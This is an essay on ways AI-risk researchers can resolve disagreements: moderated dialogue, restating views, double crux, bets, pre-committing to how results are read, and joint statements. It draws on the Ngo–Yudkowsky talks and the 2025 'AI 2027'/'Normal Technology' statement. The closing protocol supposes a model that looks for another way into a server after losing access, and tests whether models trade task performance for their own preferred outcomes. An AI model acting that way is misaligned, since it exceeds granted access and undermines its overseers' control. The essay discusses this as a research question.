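After Ngo and Yudkowsky had argued about advance predictions for most of an hour in their logged session, Soares wrote that they seemed to be going in a circle and partly talking past each other. He suggested that they take a short break, then each paraphrase the other until the other was satisfied. Yudkowsky replied that he would find this harder than usual, because "epistemic helplessness" was painful to type out. Ngo had just denied that he was recommending helplessness, so a paraphrase would probably have helped. But Ngo was also happy to change the subject, and they did.

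Soares had more success when he did the rephrasing himself. Ngo had been trying to learn what Yudkowsky thought AI could do before it became dangerous. Soares suggested that much of Ngo's hope depended on a stage of half-capable AI that Yudkowsky didn't expect to last. Yudkowsky then named a task he thought nobody could get an AI to do without the world ending: making two strawberries that are identical down to their cells and putting them on a plate. Ngo called this useful and thought it was a reasonable place to draw the line.

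In a later session, Soares offered to "beep" whenever the conversation became too vague. He thought Ngo had just learned a couple of things about Yudkowsky's model and asked him to paraphrase it, but Ngo answered that he hadn't learned much. A moderator can easily mistake a lively exchange for progress, and can quickly check by asking the participants.

The conversation did become more concrete when Ngo asked what kinds of thinking an AI would need to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky said it would have to come up with new concepts and new questions, which AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can't do. Ngo found this fairly persuasive. In their later session, he said it made him more sympathetic to the idea of a sudden jump in ability, though it also made him expect AGI to arrive later. He wasn't sure how much of the effect came from a vague feeling that intelligence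 is magic. Even so, this is one of the few places in the two sessions where either man said an argument had shifted his views.

Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far a moderator should push them towards examples. When Ngo said the format was giving diminishing returns, Yudkowsky thought the remedy might be for someone to take on the "thankless job" of shutting down every digression into abstractions. Ngo doubted this, because the argument relied heavily on some of those abstractions. Yudkowsky later added that people often learn more about an abstract question by discussing concrete ones, and admitted that he had been surprisingly bad at staying concrete himself.

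Both had a point. Yudkowsky's forecast depends on consequentialism applying to AGI, so a conversation that never mentioned it would not address their main disagreement. But they spent an hour discussing the abstraction itself without making progress, whereas the strawberry example helped Ngo learn something that Yudkowsky's theory rules out. It seems best to keep discussing the abstraction and ask for an example with every claim about it.

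Ngo said after the earlier session that he now had a reasonable outline of Yudkowsky's views but hadn't changed his mind much. He expected to move somewhat toward Yudkowsky's views after thinking it over, though probably not most of the way.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour moderated discussions, and had taken part in eight to ten over about a year when they wrote *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They say that people understand each other more easily when they can respond at once. They add that talking in private and editing the conversation before publishing it helps, because participants can ask stupid questions without embarrassment.

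### Restating the other view

Anyone can restate an opponent's view without a moderator. Bob writes down what he thinks Alice believes and why, then revises it with her corrections until she accepts it as accurate. He criticises her view only after that. In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a stricter version, the "ideological Turing test", in which Bob has to write so convincingly that readers can't tell him from someone who holds Alice's view.

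Written criticism usually skips this step. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman complained that critics often caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and announce that they have destroyed the whole position.

Even a critic who argues in good faith can misunderstand the claim he disputes. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander disputed this in AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology*, arguing that evolution on the African savanna never selected humans for success in forecasting contests, so there is little reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had overlooked what they mean by human ability, which is what people can do with training, data and tools,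 including AI, rather than what their biology allows. They read his response several times and still couldn't work out where they disagreed with him. If Alexander had sent them a paragraph restating their claim, they could have corrected it before he wrote the rest.

People can restate a view without giving it more weight. Most participants in the 2023 collaboration could list the other side's best arguments, but they hardly changed their minds. Restating views mainly saves people from spending months on a disagreement they don't have.

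### Double crux

*Double crux* is a method taught by the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Suppose Alice wants her town to build a bypass and Bob doesn't. Each lists their cruxes, the beliefs that would change their mind about the bypass if they turned out to be false. They then look for a disagreement that is a crux for both. Alice thinks most lorries on the high street are only passing through, Bob thinks they are making deliveries, and each would switch sides on the bypass if the other were right about the lorries. So they argue about the lorries instead. If they still disagree, they look for a crux of that disagreement, and so on until they reach something they can check, for example by counting lorries at both ends of town.

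At the end of the later session in 2021, Soares named two cruxes. One was whether "deep generality" is a good concept, and whether it would take AI quickly from harmless to dangerous. The other was how easily people could end the period of danger using only politics or harmless AI. These describe the dispute well, but neither leads to anything as easy to check as the lorry example, and Ngo and Yudkowsky never established that resolving either crux would change both their minds.

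A crux for one side may hardly matter to the other. Alexander considers recursive self-improvement a crux and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor barely mention it. They say little about it because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, where better design can't remove them. They accept that they are more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it, but they don't think it would lead to superintelligence.

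The method also works less well when a disagreement has many small causes. Carlsmith thought his differences with Soares were spread over many questions. If so, answering any one of them would not bring the two into agreement. The best question FRI found in 2023 would have closed only about 5% of the typical gap.

### Bets

People who bet have to give a probability and say exactly what would count as winning, so onlookers can compare their records later. Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the Olympiad worked this way, but it took them a long time to find and produced only about one bit of evidence.

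Sometimes researchers have no strong near-term disagreement to bet on. In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Larsen co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. According to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, they spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find none, since they disagree "wildly" about the long term.

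People also need to agree on how to measure the result. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that they disagree with "AI 2027" even about things people can observe now, such as how fast AI is spreading through the economy. They also think people might not know whether AGI exists even after someone has built it. A bet on its arrival could therefore end in an argument over who won.

Soares recommended finding specific disagreements first and worrying later about whether people could bet on them. This order seems right because people who start by looking for a bet tend to choose questions that are easy to settle over questions that matter to them.

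### Saying beforehand what a result would mean

Two people who agree on a test may still not accept its result. Kahneman learned this about 40 years before his lecture, when he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect. He would design an experiment, and she would agree that the result he expected would contradict her theory. When he got that result, she would find a clever reason within minutes why it fitted her theory after all. When she finally designed a test of his view and it went against him, he did the same.

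Kahneman joked that people gain 15 IQ points when they see an unwelcome result. Before an experiment, they have to reason forwards from their theory, and they struggle to think of the small change that would let it survive. Finding that change is much easier once they know the result and can work backwards from it. They are sincere when they say the test was unfair, because they have only just noticed the problem.

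To guard against this, people can write down how much each possible result should change their minds. If Alice says that a result is three times as likely on Bob's view as on hers, she commits to cutting her odds in favor of her view over Bob's to a third of their earlier value if that result occurs. Kahneman assumes in his rules for joint experiments that people will still think of objections. Both sides therefore agree in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, each may propose one more, and a mediator keeps careful records.

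A study is less useful when the researchers don't agree in advance how to interpret its results. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conservatives are more reluctant than liberals to change their minds in response to evidence. The researchers, who held rival views, listed 44 ways of measuring rigidity and kept the only one that nobody on the team objected to, which was how far people adjust their beliefs after reading evidence. However, they deliberately didn't agree on how large a difference would matter.

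Among 6,181 Americans, being one standard deviation more conservative was associated with about one point less change on a scale from −100 to 100, and some measures showed no clear difference. Everyone accepted the numbers, but Bowes and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars will see them as support for the theory that conservatives are more rigid, while others will see support for the theory that the two sides are alike. Agreeing on a threshold, such as five points, would have settled the matter, although the scholars could have disagreed about where to set it.

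People can also say in advance that an event should *not* change anyone's mind. Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" rose after GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor told new supporters that they may have misunderstood the thesis, which predicts that AI will affect society slowly even if its abilities keep growing fast. For the same reason, they said, a breakthrough the next day shouldn't count against the thesis. It was honest of them to turn down easy support, but their reasoning also means that most news about AI's abilities can't test their view.

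### The joint statement of 2025

After participants in the CSET workshop failed to find a disagreement, Carlini drafted a list of what the two sides agree on. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", revised it with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote "AI as Normal Technology", until they were all satisfied. Asterisk published it in November 2025.

Much of the statement is about "strong AGI", defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do almost everything people do, but faster and more cheaply.

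| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology that spreads gradually | How long this period will last |
| Tests of AI's abilities | AI may beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this says about replacing people at work |
| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029, but life would not be normal if it arrived within a decade | Whether present progress is leading to it |
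| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other safeguards would hold against superhuman AI |
| Self-improvement | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | Whether it would cause an intelligence explosion |

They also agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet, and that it is generally good for AI products to spread through the economy. None of them would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They oppose letting current AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons and data centres. They want developers to disclose their safety measures and independent auditors to test models during and after training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government.

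The list is valuable to officials, who can act on these proposals without first deciding which side is right about 2035. It is less impressive as evidence that the two sides agree, because several points are only about what is possible or could happen, and people with very different expectations can accept those. Both sides call AI at least as important as the internet, but one expects it to become more important than any other technology in history.

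Parts of it also aged quickly. When they signed it, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, all later than the dates they had given in April. But in his 2026 debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. The group also thought that AI wouldn't be making scientific discoveries independently by early 2029, which looks doubtful after AI's recent progress in mathematics.

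One reader asked what evidence from the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The statement doesn't answer this, but its authors said they were working together on measurements that could show which future was coming.

### Soares's case for leaving old disagreements alone

In 2023, Soares argued that trying to settle long-standing disagreements is mostly a waste of time. When he joined the field almost ten years earlier, he had hoped that people could sit in a room together until they came out agreeing. He gave rough guesses of how long he had spent trying with people whose views were far from MIRI's:

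| Person | Hours |
|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 100 (perhaps 50 to 200) |
| Daniel Dewey | 40 (perhaps over 100) |
| Nick Beckstead | 30 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 20 |
| Tom Davidson | 15 |

Soares considers Christiano one of the field's most impressive researchers, and Christiano had worked hard to understand MIRI's views. If even the two of them couldn't converge much in a hundred hours, Soares doubted that an extra hour with anyone who knew less about his position would help. He had tried plain argument, moderated discussion, slow exchanges of letters and live written debate, and none seemed to work noticeably better. He thought established researchers already agree about most things they can test easily, so their remaining disagreements are hard to settle. He had held this opinion since about 2017, so he moderated the 2021 conversations without expecting them to produce agreement.

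He advised researchers to pursue whatever direction they find promising, as long as it doesn't damage everyone else's prospects. There is a good argument for this. Suppose Alice's approach to alignment has a 20% chance of working and Bob's has an independent 10% chance. If each pursues their own, the chance that at least one works is 28%. If Alice persuades Bob to join her instead, they do better only if his help raises her approach's chance above 28%.

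Soares still recommended writing arguments down, because they can persuade bystanders even when they don't persuade the opponent. His talk at Harvard, which left the audience slightly more worried on average, fits this view. He also thought an occasional clash helps people find weak points in their own case.

Some commenters thought Soares had given up too soon. One was surprised that he had spent so little time on what he considered the most important subject in the world. The hours he listed add up to 205, or about five working weeks in almost a decade. A defender replied that others at MIRI had also tried, and that a thousand hours with one opponent would take up a good part of a year that Soares could spend on alignment itself.

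Other commenters suggested different methods. One asked how many of the hours with Christiano had used double crux, and whether either man could take a break and change his mind in private without losing face. Another wanted opponents to publish lists of experiments that would settle their disagreements, leave the experiments to other people and stop arguing until the results came in. A third reported some success when one person learned both views as deeply as possible and then matched the concepts in one to those in the other. Soares had invited people to prove him wrong, but none of these commenters described a major dispute that their method had resolved.

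A less friendly commenter said the post helps explain why engineers ignore arguments about AI risk: they see a field that can't settle basic questions and whose theories have made few distinctive predictions. If so, the field also loses some credibility with outsiders when it leaves disagreements alone. Another commenter pointed out that the 2021 conversations had helped newcomers learn what the threats are and why people disagree about them.

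### What policy needs

Soares's advice suits research much better than policy. Alice and Bob can work on different approaches, but a country can't both ban the training of larger models and allow it. His exception for research that harms everyone also covers much of this debate, since he thinks building a superintelligence would kill everyone. The people building one disagree with him, and leaving that disagreement unresolved means letting them continue.

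People can agree on a policy without agreeing on the risk. Suppose Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% and Bob puts it at 2%, and both consider a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as the cost of an auditing rule. If the rule would cut the risk by a tenth, it is worth having for anyone who puts the risk above 1%, so they both support it. A moratorium that costs 100 times as much and halves the risk is worthwhile only if the risk is above 20%, so Alice supports it and Bob doesn't.

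This is roughly the position of the two sides in the joint statement. Narayanan and Kapoor think common ground on policy matters more than agreement on beliefs. They also say that even the easy measures will be very hard to achieve, and that if people can't manage those, there is little hope for more radical ones. But an auditing rule can't satisfy someone who thinks only a moratorium would be enough. Yudkowsky and Soares need to change many people's estimates of the risk, though not necessarily Christiano's or Narayanan's.

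### Do adversaries in other sciences change their minds?

In all three of Kahneman's experimental collaborations with opponents, both sides made some predictions that turned out wrong. This disappointed him at first, but he later decided it was healthy. Researchers unconsciously choose experiments that are likely to support their views, and an opponent pushes for ones that could prove them wrong.

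Kahneman's favourite collaboration involved no experiments. The psychologist Gary Klein admired expert intuition, while Kahneman was known for studying its failures. After six or seven years, they agreed on three conditions under which people should trust an expert's intuition, and published a paper with the subtitle "A Failure to Disagree". They also became close friends. But Klein still admired experts and Kahneman still distrusted them, and Kahneman concluded that much of what had divided them was taste, which evidence doesn't change.

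He found the same stubbornness in himself. In a chapter of *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, he had relied on studies claiming, for example, that people walk more slowly after thinking about old age. When many of these studies lost credibility, he publicly retracted the chapter. He then noticed that he couldn't name any important opinion he had changed as a result.

Other adversaries report somewhat more movement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, one participant said his team had found that its clash with the existing theory was partly due to its own choice of analysis. Another said people don't change their minds much but "just open them a little wider". The survey probably makes these projects look better than they are, because nobody who had abandoned one replied.

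Mellers, Yuan and colleagues went further in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), which studied people's tendency to overestimate how many faces in a display belong to an ethnic minority. Two camps disagreed about whether people overestimate more when the same group is also a minority where they live. Language models sorted the camps' claims and suggested experiments, which the researchers improved. People did overestimate more in that case, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged. Mellers and colleagues didn't compare this with a collaboration without AI, so the convergence may not be due to the models. The question was also narrow enough for two experiments to answer.

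One study may not be enough to test a broader theory. *How Do Scientific Views Change?* describes three laboratories in different countries that held rival theories of working memory and ran a programme of experiments together instead of stopping after one paper.

Scientists who aren't defending a theory of their own seem to change their minds more readily. When researchers repeated a set of social-science experiments, most of the social scientists who had rated the original findings lost some confidence in the findings that failed to replicate and gained some in those that held up. This fits Soares's view that arguments mainly influence bystanders.

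### A protocol for two researchers

Suppose Alice is 80% confident that training a model on long tasks makes it care about certain outcomes and pursue them even in unfamiliar situations. Bob gives this claim 20%, because he thinks training mostly produces habits that depend on the situation. They want to learn why they disagree and, if possible, run an experiment that would change both their estimates. They limit the discussion to ten hours and find a moderator they both trust to keep notes.

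Alice and Bob begin by **restating** each other's views. Bob writes that Alice thinks models have secret plans, and she corrects him. She thinks only that a model can't finish a long task without comparing outcomes, and that it will keep comparing them in other settings. Alice's summary of Bob's view leaves out his suspicion that models give consistent answers about their preferences because they are copying human writing, so he adds it.

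The moderator then asks for a concrete case. They imagine a model that is repairing software when it loses access to a server it needs. Alice expects it to look for another way in. Bob says it might do that out of habit, because its training rewarded finished repairs. After twenty minutes, they find that the case doesn't separate their views.

The two researchers use **double crux** to look for a question whose answer would change both their minds a good deal. One such question is whether a model's stated preferences guide its actions even when this makes it do worse at its assigned task. A habit of finishing tasks wouldn't explain that behavior.

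Next they **design the experiment together**, and each can veto a measure they think unfair. They will ask a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes and then give it 200 unfamiliar tasks. In half of the tasks, the model can do slightly worse to bring about an outcome it preferred in those choices, and in the other half, to bring about one it seemed not to care about. They will measure how much more often, in percentage points, it does this in the first half than in the second.

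Before running the test, they **state how they would read each result**. Alice thinks a gap of at least 20 points has a 50% chance of appearing if her claim is true and a 10% chance if it is false. For a gap under 5 points, her figures are 20% if the claim is true and 60% if it is false. Bob thinks the large gap is only twice as likely if her claim is true, because the tasks might cue the model to play the same character as in its earlier answers. They therefore remove all shared wording and run the two parts separately. Bob then accepts Alice's figures.

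| Gap | Alice (now 80%) | Bob, first design (now 20%) | Bob, revised design (now 20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 20 points | 95% | 33% | 56% |
| 5 to 20 points | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Under 5 points | 57% | 13% | 8% |

These figures imply that Alice gives a large gap a 42% probability and Bob gives it 18%, so they can now **bet**. If Bob pays Alice $70 for a large gap and she pays him $30 otherwise, each expects to gain $12. The bet gives onlookers a simple record, but the table matters more to Alice and Bob.

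Suppose the gap turns out to be 3 points, and Alice soon objects that the tasks were too short for the model's goals to matter. Under Kahneman's rule, she may propose one more experiment with longer tasks, but she must say beforehand how she would interpret its results. In the meantime, she moves to 57%, and the moderator's notes record that she had called the first test fair.

Finally, they write a **joint statement** that covers the experiment, the objection about task length and their current probabilities. Alice is at 57% and Bob at 8%, so her odds are still 16 times his. They also agree that developers should run the longer test before letting a model work for weeks without supervision, since it is cheap enough to be worth doing even if Bob's 8% is right. If the ten hours are up by then, they follow Soares's advice and go back to their own research.
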